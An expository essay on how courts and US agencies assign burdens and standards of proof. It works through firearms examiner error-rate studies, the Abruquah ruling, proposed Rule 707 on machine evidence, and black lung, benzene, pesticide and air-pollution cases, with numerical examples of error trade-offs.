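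A small study can find no errors by luck. Examiners who make a false match in 3% of comparisons will still complete 100 comparisons without one about 5% of the time. A cautious judge would therefore treat a perfect score on 100 comparisons as compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. This guard band around the error rate resolves the doubt against the party offering the expert. The margin should be wider if the answers are not independent, a problem that *A Bayesian approach* raises about these studies. A thousand comparisons by 50 examiners provide less information than the same number by a thousand examiners, because one careless person can make many of the mistakes.

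Firearms examiners work on the theory that manufacturing leaves each gun with tiny irregularities, which mark the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. In the first of two studies by the Ames Laboratory, 218 examiners each received 15 sets of four cartridge cases, fired from 25 new handguns of the same model with the same type of ammunition. Error rates in both studies were in the low single digits, but examiners gave more inconclusive answers than in less rigorous studies, according to the ABA Journal's *Expert can't offer 'unqualified opinion' that crime scene bullets match suspect's gun*.

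The second study, run with the FBI, covered bullets as well. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports false positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%. Thirteen examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and six of those thirteen made 33. A defendant therefore learns little from the average unless he also knows how accurate the examiner in his case is.

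### Three scores for the same answers

The largest dispute is about inconclusive results, where examiners say they can't tell. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns and report 10 identifications, 340 inconclusive results and 650 exclusions. The error rate depends on how the researchers score the 340 inconclusive results.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
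|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Left out | 10 / 660 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

Researchers almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. Khan and Carriquiry trace the practice to the late 1990s. The Collaborative Testing Service, which tests examiners' proficiency, scored these answers as errors until about 1998. Trial testimony suggests that the service stopped doing so partly because error rates in firearms work were high.

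The argument for the 1% figure is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" does not tell a jury that the defendant's gun fired the bullet, and that a bullet may be so damaged that "inconclusive" is the right answer. But this scoring method rewards caution in a test, since an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to all 1,000 pairs would have an error rate of zero. If the same examiners are less cautious in real cases, the 1% figure is too low. Turning a tenth of the inconclusive answers into identifications would produce 44 false matches instead of 10, an error rate of 4.4%.

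The 35% figure is a better estimate of how often examiners fail to exclude a gun that did not fire the bullet than of how often they wrongly identify such a gun as the source, which it estimates poorly. In this example, a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet has a 35% chance of not getting the "exclusion" he would want the jury to hear. That can matter a great deal when the other evidence against him is strong.

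### Volunteers and real cases

Khan and Carriquiry argue that even a well-scored study would not give the error rate for the profession, because the examiners in these studies volunteer. The second Ames study also accepted only members of the examiners' professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Courts do not require expert witnesses to meet these conditions. When Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database, only 38% were both current members and public employees. The 60 were not a random sample either, but they show that the study's entry rules excluded many people who testify. Accredited laboratories have to test their staff, so the examiners who qualified for the study may well have been better than those who did not.

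Missing answers may also cause a study to understate the error rate. Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that examiners who made more than their share of errors also left more comparisons unanswered. Suppose 90 examiners err once in 100 comparisons, ten err once in 10, and each receives 20 pairs. If everyone finished, the study would record 38 errors in 2,000 answers, or 1.9%. If the ten weaker examiners answered only half of their pairs, it would record 28 errors in 1,900 answers, or about 1.5%.

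The examiners reply that the tests are harder than their ordinary work. Participants in the second Ames study complained that they could not fire more test shots from the gun and did not know how much time had passed between shots. The types of guns and ammunition in the study also made the comparisons difficult. In a real case examiners can often fire more test shots, which might prevent some errors. But the details of a real case, such as a suspect's confession, could bias an examiner toward finding a match.

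These arguments point in opposite directions, and a study of volunteers can't show which effect is larger. Laboratories could find out by mixing test items into ordinary casework without telling the examiner. PCAST listed blind testing among the features it wanted in such studies.

### *Abruquah v. State*

Maryland's highest court faced these disputes in the case of Kobina Abruquah, whose roommate died of five gunshot wounds in 2012. Abruquah told police that he owned two guns, including a Taurus revolver. At his second trial, in 2018, a police examiner testified that four bullets and a fragment from the scene had been fired from the Taurus. The trial judge had barred the examiner from claiming scientific certainty but let him identify the Taurus as the source. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

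In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, the court ordered a new trial by four votes to three (Fader, 2023). Chief Justice Fader applied the *Daubert* factors, which Maryland had adopted in 2020, along with five others. He held that the research could support testimony that marks on a bullet are consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun fired it. The state argued that admitting the examiner's opinion had made no difference, since a jailhouse informant had also testified that Abruquah confessed. The court could accept that argument only if it was convinced beyond reasonable doubt that the opinion had not influenced the verdict, and it was not convinced.

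The lawyers had cited studies with error rates from zero to 50%. The Baltimore Sun's *Md. Supreme Court imposes limits on ballistics evidence used to link guns to crimes* (2023) attributes this range largely to how inconclusive answers were scored. Justice Steven Gould, dissenting, thought the court should not worry about those answers. He found the record reassuring about examiners' reliability when they do reach a conclusion. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners called his analysis persuasive in its response to the ruling.

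A jury needs an answer to Gould's question, but none of the three error rates is enough to answer it without a base rate. Suppose that examiners attribute to a gun 75% of the bullets it fired and 1% of the bullets it did not fire. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 75. If the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the defendant's gun fired the bullet, an identification raises the probability to about 99%. If the police picked the gun at random from 50, one of which fired the bullet, an identification raises the probability only to about 60%.

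The majority's compromise also has a drawback. Jurors who hear "consistent with" cannot tell whether thousands of revolvers would leave such marks or hardly any other gun would. If examiners are as accurate as Gould believed, the phrase understates the strength of the evidence, and some guilty people will go free. A judge could instead let the examiner report a match and require the prosecutor to give the jury the error rates and explain how the researchers scored inconclusive answers.

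Fader considered only the studies that the trial judge had seen. He wrote that the newer ones the state cited on appeal, including a blind testing programme, would have to wait for another case. Maryland's courts have since applied the distinction he drew. The Appellate Court of Maryland reversed the murder and conspiracy convictions of a man named Mickens because the trial judge had admitted a firearms opinion that *Abruquah* did not allow. In August 2025 a Maryland appeals court upheld testimony that a single unknown firearm "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

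Good figures on how often judges ask for an error rate are hard to find. Khan and Carriquiry report that when a party disputes an error rate, the judge nearly always finds it low enough to favour admission, often based on black-box studies. The rules committee's reporter found overstatement by a forensic expert in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, which suggests that many judges had not compared experts' claims with the research.

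### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by presenting a computer's conclusion without calling an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match introduced by someone who ran the software but does not know how it works. Nobody can cross-examine the program, and the witness cannot explain its errors.

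In response, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence. The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The department later argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover the evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem is already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

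Other critics worried that the rule would keep out good evidence. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that it would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts needed to defend a reliable program. Some commentators wanted to allow unbiased validation tests in place of an expert. The committee's May 2026 redraft ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof of reliability in "exceptional circumstances".

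The committee did not recommend adopting even this version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any form of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, expert panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider project on AI rules (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

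The committee has agreed more readily on a proposal to write the preponderance test into Rule 104(a), which governs a judge's preliminary findings on whether evidence is admissible. It voted unanimously in May to publish the amendment for comment. The amendment would confirm how sure a judge must be about a disputed fact, but a defendant facing an unexplained facial recognition match would still have to persuade the judge that the program's error rate matters to whether the match is admitted.

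## Agency hearings: black lung claims, benzene and pesticides

Federal agencies in the United States settle many disputes in their own hearings, without a jury. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency, hears the evidence and makes a decision, which the agency's head or an appeals board can overturn. These hearings determine whether a sick miner receives benefits, whether a fund manager may keep working and whether a company may keep selling a pesticide. Agencies also hold hearings before they issue some general rules, such as limits on chemicals in workplace air.

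Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which Congress passed in 1946, sets the default for these hearings. It puts "the burden of proof" on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. In a prohibition regime the proponent is usually the authority that wants to punish or stop someone, and in a permission regime it is the person applying for a licence. It is harder to say who should carry the burden when the science is unsettled and an agency wants to tighten an existing limit or take back a licence.

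### How strong the proof must be

In 1971 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a disciplinary case against Steadman, who managed several mutual funds. The SEC found by a preponderance of the evidence that he had broken the antifraud laws, and it permanently barred him from the investment advisory business. Steadman argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing proof because the penalty was so severe and the evidence of his intent was circumstantial. An appeals court had accepted much the same argument in another fraud case.

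The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Steadman in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). Justice Brennan held that the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act determined the standard of proof, and that it required only a preponderance of the evidence. Under Kaplan's formula, this standard implies that barring an honest manager is no worse than leaving a dishonest one in charge of other people's savings.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach to ordinary civil lawsuits in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Sales representatives had sued a food distributor near Washington, D.C., for overtime pay. The company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts, and it had the burden of proving the exemption. The trial court ruled for the workers because the company had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence, a standard that only one federal appeals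 court applied to these exemptions.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a preponderance was enough. He allowed for a stricter standard when a statute sets one, when the Constitution requires one (as it does before a state can end someone's parental rights), and in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action, such as revoking citizenship. The workers had argued that employers control most of the evidence and that many workers are poor. Kavanaugh answered that the same is true in discrimination suits under Title VII, where a preponderance is enough.

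If clear and convincing evidence means a probability of at least 75%, the stricter rule gave wrongly denying overtime three times the weight of wrongly awarding it. A worker whose job was 60% likely to be exempt would have won under that rule but now loses. Kavanaugh declined to "choose sides in a policy debate" about whether such workers deserve the extra protection.

### Ties in black lung cases

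The Labor Department had protected workers who claimed benefits by moving the burden of persuasion instead of raising the standard of proof. Under its "true doubt" rule, the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The department had applied the rule to injured dock workers for more than 50 years and to coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, for more than 15 years.

Two such claims reached the Supreme Court in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years. The administrative law judge found the evidence balanced on whether he had black lung and whether it had totally disabled him, and resolved both points in his favour. Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck while working for a port company and died of nerve cancer soon afterwards. His widow said the injury had disabled and killed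 him. The judge in her case also found the evidence equally balanced and awarded her benefits.

The Court ruled against both claimants by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held that "burden of proof" in the 1946 Act means the burden of persuasion, so a claimant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The phrase had once been ambiguous, but she argued that judges and textbook writers had largely settled on persuasion after a 1923 decision by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. She also relied on *Steadman*. A standard of proof such as preponderance makes sense only for a party who has to persuade, because a party who only has to produce evidence does not have to reach any particular probability.

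Justice David Souter, dissenting, argued that Congress had meant only the burden of production. The House committee's report said that every proponent has "the burden of coming forward with sufficient evidence". Both committees' reports also said that other parties seeking a different result have a burden to maintain, but two opponents cannot both carry the burden of persuasion on the same point. An early version of the bill had said "burden of proceeding". On Souter's reading, the Act did not assign the burden of persuasion, and each agency could do so under its own statute. He noted that the Court had itself taken the production view in 1983 and had relied on that decision in *Wards Cove*.

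O'Connor has better evidence of how lawyers generally used the phrase by 1946, and Souter probably has better evidence of what the committees thought they were enacting. The majority cared more about the words of the statute, and it worried that Souter's reading would let every agency choose its own rule, although the Act was meant to make agencies' procedures more uniform.

When the standard of proof is 50%, the burden of persuasion matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced. This may be common in these hearings, because when two doctors read the same X-ray differently, a judge without medical training may have no good reason to prefer either reading. Suppose 100 miners each have a claim that is exactly 50% likely to be sound. Under the true doubt rule, all of them receive benefits, about 50 wrongly. Under the rule in *Greenwich Collieries*, none of them do, and about 50 disabled miners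 are wrongly denied.

A tie-breaking rule produces the same number of mistakes whichever side it favors, so even a slight preference for one kind of error is enough to justify it. Congress seems to have had such a preference. A 1972 Senate report on black lung benefits described a "clear need to resolve doubts in favor of the disabled miner". But Congress had not put that into the statute, and O'Connor found the department's regulation on the subject too vague to override the default.

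The ruling did not change the department's presumptions. The judge had presumed that Ondecko's disease came from his work because he had spent at least ten years in the mines, and the employer had to rebut this. Such a presumption can help a miner more than a tie-breaker, because it applies even if he has no other evidence on the point.

### Benzene and the missing risk estimate

Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuel and solvents and to make many other chemicals. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. By 1976 OSHA's research arm considered it proven that benzene causes leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, but the studies were of heavy exposure and did not show how risk changed with dose. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit to 1 ppm.

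For any substance that causes cancer, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless there was clear proof of a safe one, and it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It therefore did not base the new benzene limit on a finding that 10 ppm was dangerous, and it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible, not on whether 10 ppm posed a significant risk. In effect, OSHA's null hypothesis was that benzene is dangerous at every dose. Employers had little hope of disproving this, since any study can miss a small enough risk.

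In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by a vote of five to four. The statute defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces, and Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned in the lead opinion that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. He concluded that OSHA had to find that exposure at the existing limit posed a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce. Citing the default rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, he put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

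Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour that contained 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them. He added that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could use assumptions that erred toward overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

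The cost of the new limit varied between industries. By OSHA's figures, the limit would have reduced benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. More than two-thirds of them worked in rubber manufacturing, where the initial cost was about $1,390 per worker, compared with $82,000 in the refineries that made benzene. If the new limit removed a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the initial cost per death prevented would be about $1.4 million in rubber plants and $82 million in refineries. Stevens did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits.

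*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law review comment, called the ruling "lengthy and confusing". Only two other justices joined the part of Stevens's opinion that placed the burden of proof on OSHA. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with most of the rest but thought OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. Justice Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to OSHA.

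Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that scientists could not yet measure the size of the risk. OSHA would therefore often be unable to make the finding that Stevens required, even if later research might show that the danger was considerable. In the meantime, workers would bear the consumer's risk under a statute that Congress had passed to protect them.

A rough calculation supports Marshall. Suppose that 7 in every 1,000 people die of leukaemia anyway and that a working life at 10 ppm raises the figure to 8. Researchers would have to follow about 45,000 workers until they died to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level. That is more people than the new limit would have helped, and most of those it would have helped were breathing far less than 10 ppm. A direct study would probably miss even the one-in-a-thousand risk that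 Stevens thought might be significant.

Because Stevens allowed cautious assumptions, OSHA could also meet the burden by estimating the risk at low doses from what had happened at high ones. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called it "undisputed" in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that benzene poses significant health risks. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987. This time it estimated that a working life at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example. The burden of proof had delayed the limit by nine years.

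For other substances, the evidence did not meet the benzene test. A Justice Department brief describes a 1985 decision in which the Labor Secretary applied the test to dust in cottonseed oil mills. The Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit on the dust would substantially reduce, although all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity like that of the dust in cotton textile mills and recommended medical surveillance of the workers.

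### Pesticides: the maker must persuade

American pesticide law takes the opposite approach to unsettled science. A company may not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and the product must not cause harm to people or the environment that is unreasonable given its costs and benefits. Before 1964, a company could force the Agriculture Secretary, who then ran the system, to register a product "under protest" even if he was convinced that it was dangerous. He could act against it only after it had gone on sale, and then had to prove that it broke the law. Congress abolished protest registration in 1964, so companies then needed the government's approval before they could sell a product.

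Under the eCFR's *Title 40*, the online edition of the federal environmental regulations, anyone who wants the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cancel a pesticide registration must first present an affirmative case, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever wants the product registered. This was still the rule in August 2026. Under a separate EPA regulation on reviews of risky pesticides, the burden of persuasion is "always" on the proponents of registration. A company that later wants to reverse a cancellation must show that there is substantial new evidence, according to the eCFR.

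Many registrations end without a hearing. In 1986 EPA announced that it would cancel about 300 products containing the weedkiller dinoseb, after studies suggested that it could cause sterility in men and birth defects. According to the Justice Department's 1990 Supreme Court brief in *Northwest Food Processors Association, et al. v. William K. Reilly*, only six companies asked for hearings, on fewer than 40 products. The other registrations lapsed automatically. After the six companies also gave up, food processors and growers who wanted to keep using dinoseb could not force EPA to hold a hearing. These users bore part of the producer's risk, the risk that the cancellation was a mistake, but had no way to contest the cancellation.

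The leading case on the split burden is the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), which the court first decided in 1976. It concerned heptachlor and chlordane, insecticides used on corn, lawns and gardens. In 1974, EPA began proceedings to cancel them. Cancellation can take years, so in 1975 EPA also moved to suspend most uses in the meantime. Velsicol, the only manufacturer, asked for a hearing.

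EPA relied on five mouse studies and one rat study, which pointed to liver cancer in animals that had eaten the chemicals. It also showed that more than 90% of Americans had residues in their body fat. Studies of people gave no basis for judging whether the chemicals were safe. Velsicol replied that mice develop tumours too easily to be a good guide, that few of the tumours had spread, and that people's exposure was too small to matter.

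The administrative law judge recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the chemicals "conclusively" caused cancer in laboratory animals. He conceded that the head of EPA, Russell Train, could reach the opposite conclusion on the same record, and Train did. Train adopted the judge's factual findings but ruled that the evidence only had to show that the chemicals probably caused cancer in the animals, and he suspended most uses.

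The D.C. Circuit largely upheld him. EPA had to present a case, but it did not have to establish that the pesticides were unsafe. Velsicol then had to answer that case, and gaps in the evidence counted against the company. For example, the animals had swallowed the chemicals, whereas gardeners mostly inhaled them or absorbed them through the skin. The court held that once EPA had shown a hazard from one kind of exposure, and residues in human tissue, Velsicol had to rebut the inference that other kinds were dangerous too. Velsicol had not offered even a theory of why they would be harmless.

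Train also resolved doubt about benefits in favor of suspension. He suspended many farm uses simply because nobody had presented evidence that they were worth the risk. He let some others continue, including those on strawberries and pineapples, after finding that their benefits outweighed the risks and that good alternatives were generally lacking. He delayed the ban on production for use on corn until August 1976 so that farmers could switch to inspecting their fields and treating only infested ones.

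### Whether the pesticide rule still stands

Velsicol asked for a rehearing, arguing that EPA had the burden of proof under the Administrative Procedure Act because it was the proponent of the suspension. The D.C. Circuit refused in a supplemental opinion in 1977. It said that "burden of proof" in the 1946 Act meant only the burden of production, which EPA had met. It also held that the pesticide statute had "otherwise provided" in 1964, when Congress decided that the public should not bear the risk of uncertainty about a poison's safety.

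In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Supreme Court rejected the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 1946 Act. The pesticide rule now depends entirely on whether the pesticide statute makes an exception. EPA's regulations cannot create one on their own, because section 556(d) allows exceptions only by statute.

The statute arguably does not make an exception. Congress amended it in 1972 to require suspension hearings to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the D.C. Circuit based the shift in the burden mainly on a committee report, a speech and earlier court decisions. O'Connor gave little weight to committee reports on the 1946 Act and wrote that the Court does "not lightly presume exemptions" from it. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

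The case for the exception is stronger. The 1964 report specifically addresses the burden of proof, and the amendment abolished the kind of registration that had put the burden on the government. In the benzene case, Stevens contrasted workplace law with statutes that make industry prove safety, and cited the D.C. Circuit's pesticide ruling as an example. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the Supreme Court did not criticise that part of the ruling.

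It is also unclear who the "proponent" is when an agency reconsiders a licence. Two New York bar associations warned in 1945 that the applicant seems to be the proponent if the agency grants a licence, while the agency seems to be the proponent if it refuses one. A company applying for a new registration would have to persuade EPA under almost any reading of the term. EPA's position is weakest when it suspends a product, because it is asking for an order that ends an existing permission before the cancellation hearing. The D.C. Circuit answered that the public faces the same danger while it waits for that hearing.

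### The same cancer evidence under each rule

Suppose that a chemical causes tumours in mice, that most people are exposed to small amounts of it, and that no study shows what those amounts do to humans. Suppose also that a fair reading of the evidence gives a 30% chance that lifelong exposure kills 10 in 1,000 people and a 70% chance that it kills nobody.

| Rule | What must be proved | Likely result |
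|---|---|---|
| Benzene ruling | OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not | existing limit stays |
| OSHA's earlier cancer policy | employers must clearly prove that some level is safe | lowest feasible limit |
| Pesticide hearing | EPA must present a case, then the maker must show that the risk is not unreasonable | product withdrawn unless its benefits are large |

OSHA loses under the benzene ruling if the question is whether the chemical kills people at this dose, because it probably does not. If OSHA may instead use the average risk across both possibilities, it wins on the same evidence, because that average is 3 in 1,000, above the level Stevens thought might be significant. Stevens's wording seems to require the first, stricter test, although his allowance for cautious assumptions supports using the average.

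The pesticide maker loses because the statutory test is whether the risk is unreasonable, and a 30% chance that a product kills 1% of the people exposed is a serious risk, even though the product is probably harmless. Placing the burden of persuasion on the maker would not by itself explain this result. If the maker only had to show that its product was probably harmless, a 70% probability would be enough to win. EPA might therefore win this case even if a court held that the agency bore the burden of persuasion.

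The burden matters more when nobody has produced any evidence on a point, as with the farm uses that Train suspended. If EPA bore the burden of persuasion, it would have to investigate the benefits of each crop use and the danger of each kind of exposure before acting. Under the present rule, the pesticide's maker has a reason to pay for those studies. Employers who used benzene had less reason to pay for research on low doses, because the old limit would stay in place as long as the risk at those doses was unknown.

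## Pollution limits: who may choose the measurement method

To enforce a numerical pollution limit, an agency has to prove that a particular plant exceeded it. Two ways of measuring the same smoke or wastewater can give results on opposite sides of the limit, so whoever chooses the method partly decides which plants count as violators.

### What the number leaves open

Colorado limits smoke from power stations to 20% opacity, a measure of how much light the smoke blocks. In the official test, EPA's Method 9, a trained observer stands with his back to the sun and judges the plume's density by eye. A continuous opacity monitor sends a beam of light across the inside of the chimney and measures how much is lost. The observer sees the smoke for a short time on one day, while the monitor measures it day and night. A plant could pass one test and fail the other under the same limit.

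A limit can even depend on which instruments are available. EPA once proposed to ban any discharge of 129 pollutants in certain cooling water from power plants. Companies objected that no laboratory can confirm that a substance is completely absent (Koorse 1989, *False Positives, Detection Limits, and Other Laboratory Imperfections*). EPA changed "no discharge" to "no detectable" discharge and set the detection limit at 10 micrograms per litre. Without a fixed detection limit, the legal limit would have become stricter each time someone built a more sensitive instrument.

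The method also determines the margin of error in a reading. Koorse, a lawyer for industry, gave the example of a permit limit of 10, a reading of 11 and a test accurate to within 2. In *Amoco Oil Co. v. EPA*, a case about lead in gasoline, a court wrote that an agency cannot find a violation when the excess is within the range of probable measurement error. Under that rule, which is a form of guarded rejection, a reading of 11 would not establish a violation.

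EPA answered that it had already allowed for measurement error when it set the waste water limits. If so, a second allowance would be too generous. Suppose good equipment can keep a discharge at 8 and EPA adds 2 for error to get a limit of 10. If courts also excuse readings up to 12, a plant can discharge 10 all year without penalty, a quarter more than it would with good equipment. Koorse conceded that EPA's position might have merit if the agency always made the allowance properly, but said it had not done so consistently.

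### *Kaiser Steel* and the Hayden power station

In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.* (1984), a federal trial court in California held that EPA could prove a smoke violation at a blast furnace only with Method 9. EPA therefore could not prove a violation if no certified observer had been watching, however much other evidence it had. This left the public bearing the consumer's risk, the risk that a real violation would go unproved, for nearly all the hours in the year.

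A case about the Hayden power station in Colorado showed how large that risk could be. State rules required the station to run continuous monitors, calibrate them daily and report the results every quarter. The owners' reports showed that smoke had exceeded 20% opacity at least 19,727 times in five years. In the same period, the state issued two notices of violation and collected one $3,000 penalty.

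The monitors took a reading every six minutes, so two boilers running continuously for five years would have produced about 876,000 readings. If each reported excess was one reading, smoke was over the limit at least 2% of the time. An observer who watched one chimney for six minutes at a random time would have had roughly that chance of seeing a violation, and ten such visits would have raised the chance to only about 20%.

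The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the owners under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. The owners replied that only Method 9 could prove a violation. The judge rejected this defence in *Sierra Club v. Public Service Co. of Colorado, Inc* (Babcock, 1995), holding that the monitor reports were reliable evidence and left no real dispute about the violations.

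His most damaging point against the owners was that, in an earlier dispute about another plant, the lead owner had asked officials to treat monitor data as "conclusive evidence" and drop an alleged violation because of the "known limitations" of Method 9. A company that can use the monitor when it shows compliance and insist on the observer when the monitor shows a violation has two chances to escape liability.

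Babcock also worried about access, because a citizens' group has no right to enter a power station and he thought an observer would probably need to. The group would have to ask the owners, who could refuse or choose a day when the equipment was working well. He wanted "continuous compliance, not contrived compliance". This argument is weaker when EPA is the plaintiff, because its inspectors may enter without the owner's consent, although they often announce their visits.

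Congress had also changed the law since *Kaiser Steel*. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required courts to consider how long a violation lasted "as established by any credible evidence", including evidence other than the official test. That wording concerns the size of the penalty and does not clearly cover whether a violation occurred. During the debates, Senator Chafee had described a narrower rule, under which EPA would first prove a violation with the formal test and could then use other evidence to show that the violation continued or that there were others. But a Senate committee report said that courts could consider any admissible evidence and that the amendment overruled *Kaiser Steel* on this point. Babcock relied on the report. The owners later agreed to a draft settlement that included $2 million in penalties, according to High Country News.

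### The credible evidence rule

EPA made the broader reading explicit two years later. Its *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) removed regulatory language that people had read as making the official tests, known as reference tests, the only means of proof. The new text allows "any credible evidence" that bears on whether a plant would have complied if someone had performed the reference test. The agency's *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997) mentions monitor data, engineering analyses and witness testimony. EPA, states and citizens may use such evidence to prove a violation, and companies may use it to disprove one.

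The rule left the burden of persuasion on the party alleging a violation and did not change the standard of proof, but that party no longer needed a test result that might not exist. EPA and environmental groups called the change "housekeeping", according to the trade press report *Credible evidence heads for courts*, but industry groups challenged the rule in court.

They objected that EPA had tightened its limits without the required rulemaking for each one, since a more sensitive test might find a violation where the old test would have found none. EPA had set the limits by using particular tests to measure what the best current technology could consistently achieve, so in their view each limit made sense only together with its test. They relied on *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit had made EPA explain why it set a limit with one technique and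 enforced it with another.

The second part of the objection was about how often companies would be tested. Emissions vary even at a well-run plant, and industry said that infrequent testing had allowed for this. If a plant exceeds its limit in one of every 1,000 six-minute periods, an observer who checks one period a year would catch a violation about once in a thousand years, while a continuous monitor would record about 88 every year.

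EPA replied that the numbers in the standards had not changed and that companies had always had to meet them. *EPA Issues Credible Evidence Air Rule* (Johnson, 1997) quotes EPA's position that a limit applies continuously "unless the emission standard specifically provides otherwise". EPA also promised that the reference test would remain the benchmark. The government's lawyers later wrote in a brief, *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues, 1999), that any substitute must reliably measure the same concentration or mass of the pollutant over the same period.

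That promise is a better answer to the complaint about more sensitive instruments than to the complaint about constant monitoring, whose merit could differ from one standard to the next. If EPA based a limit on a few test runs at good plants, it could easily have missed brief peaks that even the best plants cannot avoid. Enforcing the limit at every moment would then require more than EPA had shown to be achievable. The objection fails if EPA used long records from continuous monitors, because those records already include the peaks.

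The D.C. Circuit declined to decide the question in the abstract. In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), Judge Randolph wrote that there were about 130 reference tests and no fixed list of what might count as credible evidence, so the court could not tell which limits the rule would affect. The court dismissed the challenge as unripe, or premature. A company that EPA later sued could argue that the rule had altered the limit in its case.

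The dismissal left the rule in force and the main objection undecided. Randolph accepted that one challenge would have cost industry less than a series of defences, but he did not think that justified an early ruling. In practice the dismissal favours EPA, because a company has to risk a judgment against it to find out whether its objection is sound. By the time EPA published the rule, fifteen states had moved in the same direction by submitting revised plans for enforcing air standards, and state officials told the court that some agencies had brought cases on credible evidence alone.

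### Any test or every test

The dispute over the rule is partly about arithmetic. Suppose an authority has three independent tests for the same violation, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant firm and an 80% chance of detecting a violator. The overall chances of a false finding and of detection depend on how many tests must show a violation.

| Tests that must show a violation | Compliant firm found in violation | Violator found in violation |
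|---|---|---|
| The one test named in advance | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of the three | 14% | 99% |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% |

A compliant firm passes all three tests with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the authority may choose the worst result, the producer's risk is therefore about 14%, nearly three times the 5% risk from a single test. If the firm may rely on any test it passed, all three must show a violation, and the authority catches a violator with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

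Requiring two of the three reduces both risks compared with a single test, because the court has more evidence and neither side chooses which part of it counts. This is the best argument for the credible evidence rule. A judge who hears every result can weigh them together, whereas under *Kaiser Steel* she had to ignore all but one. But the benefit depends on her learning about all the tests, including those the firm passed. If an authority runs three tests and reports only the one that the firm failed, the judge will think the first row of the table applies when the second does.

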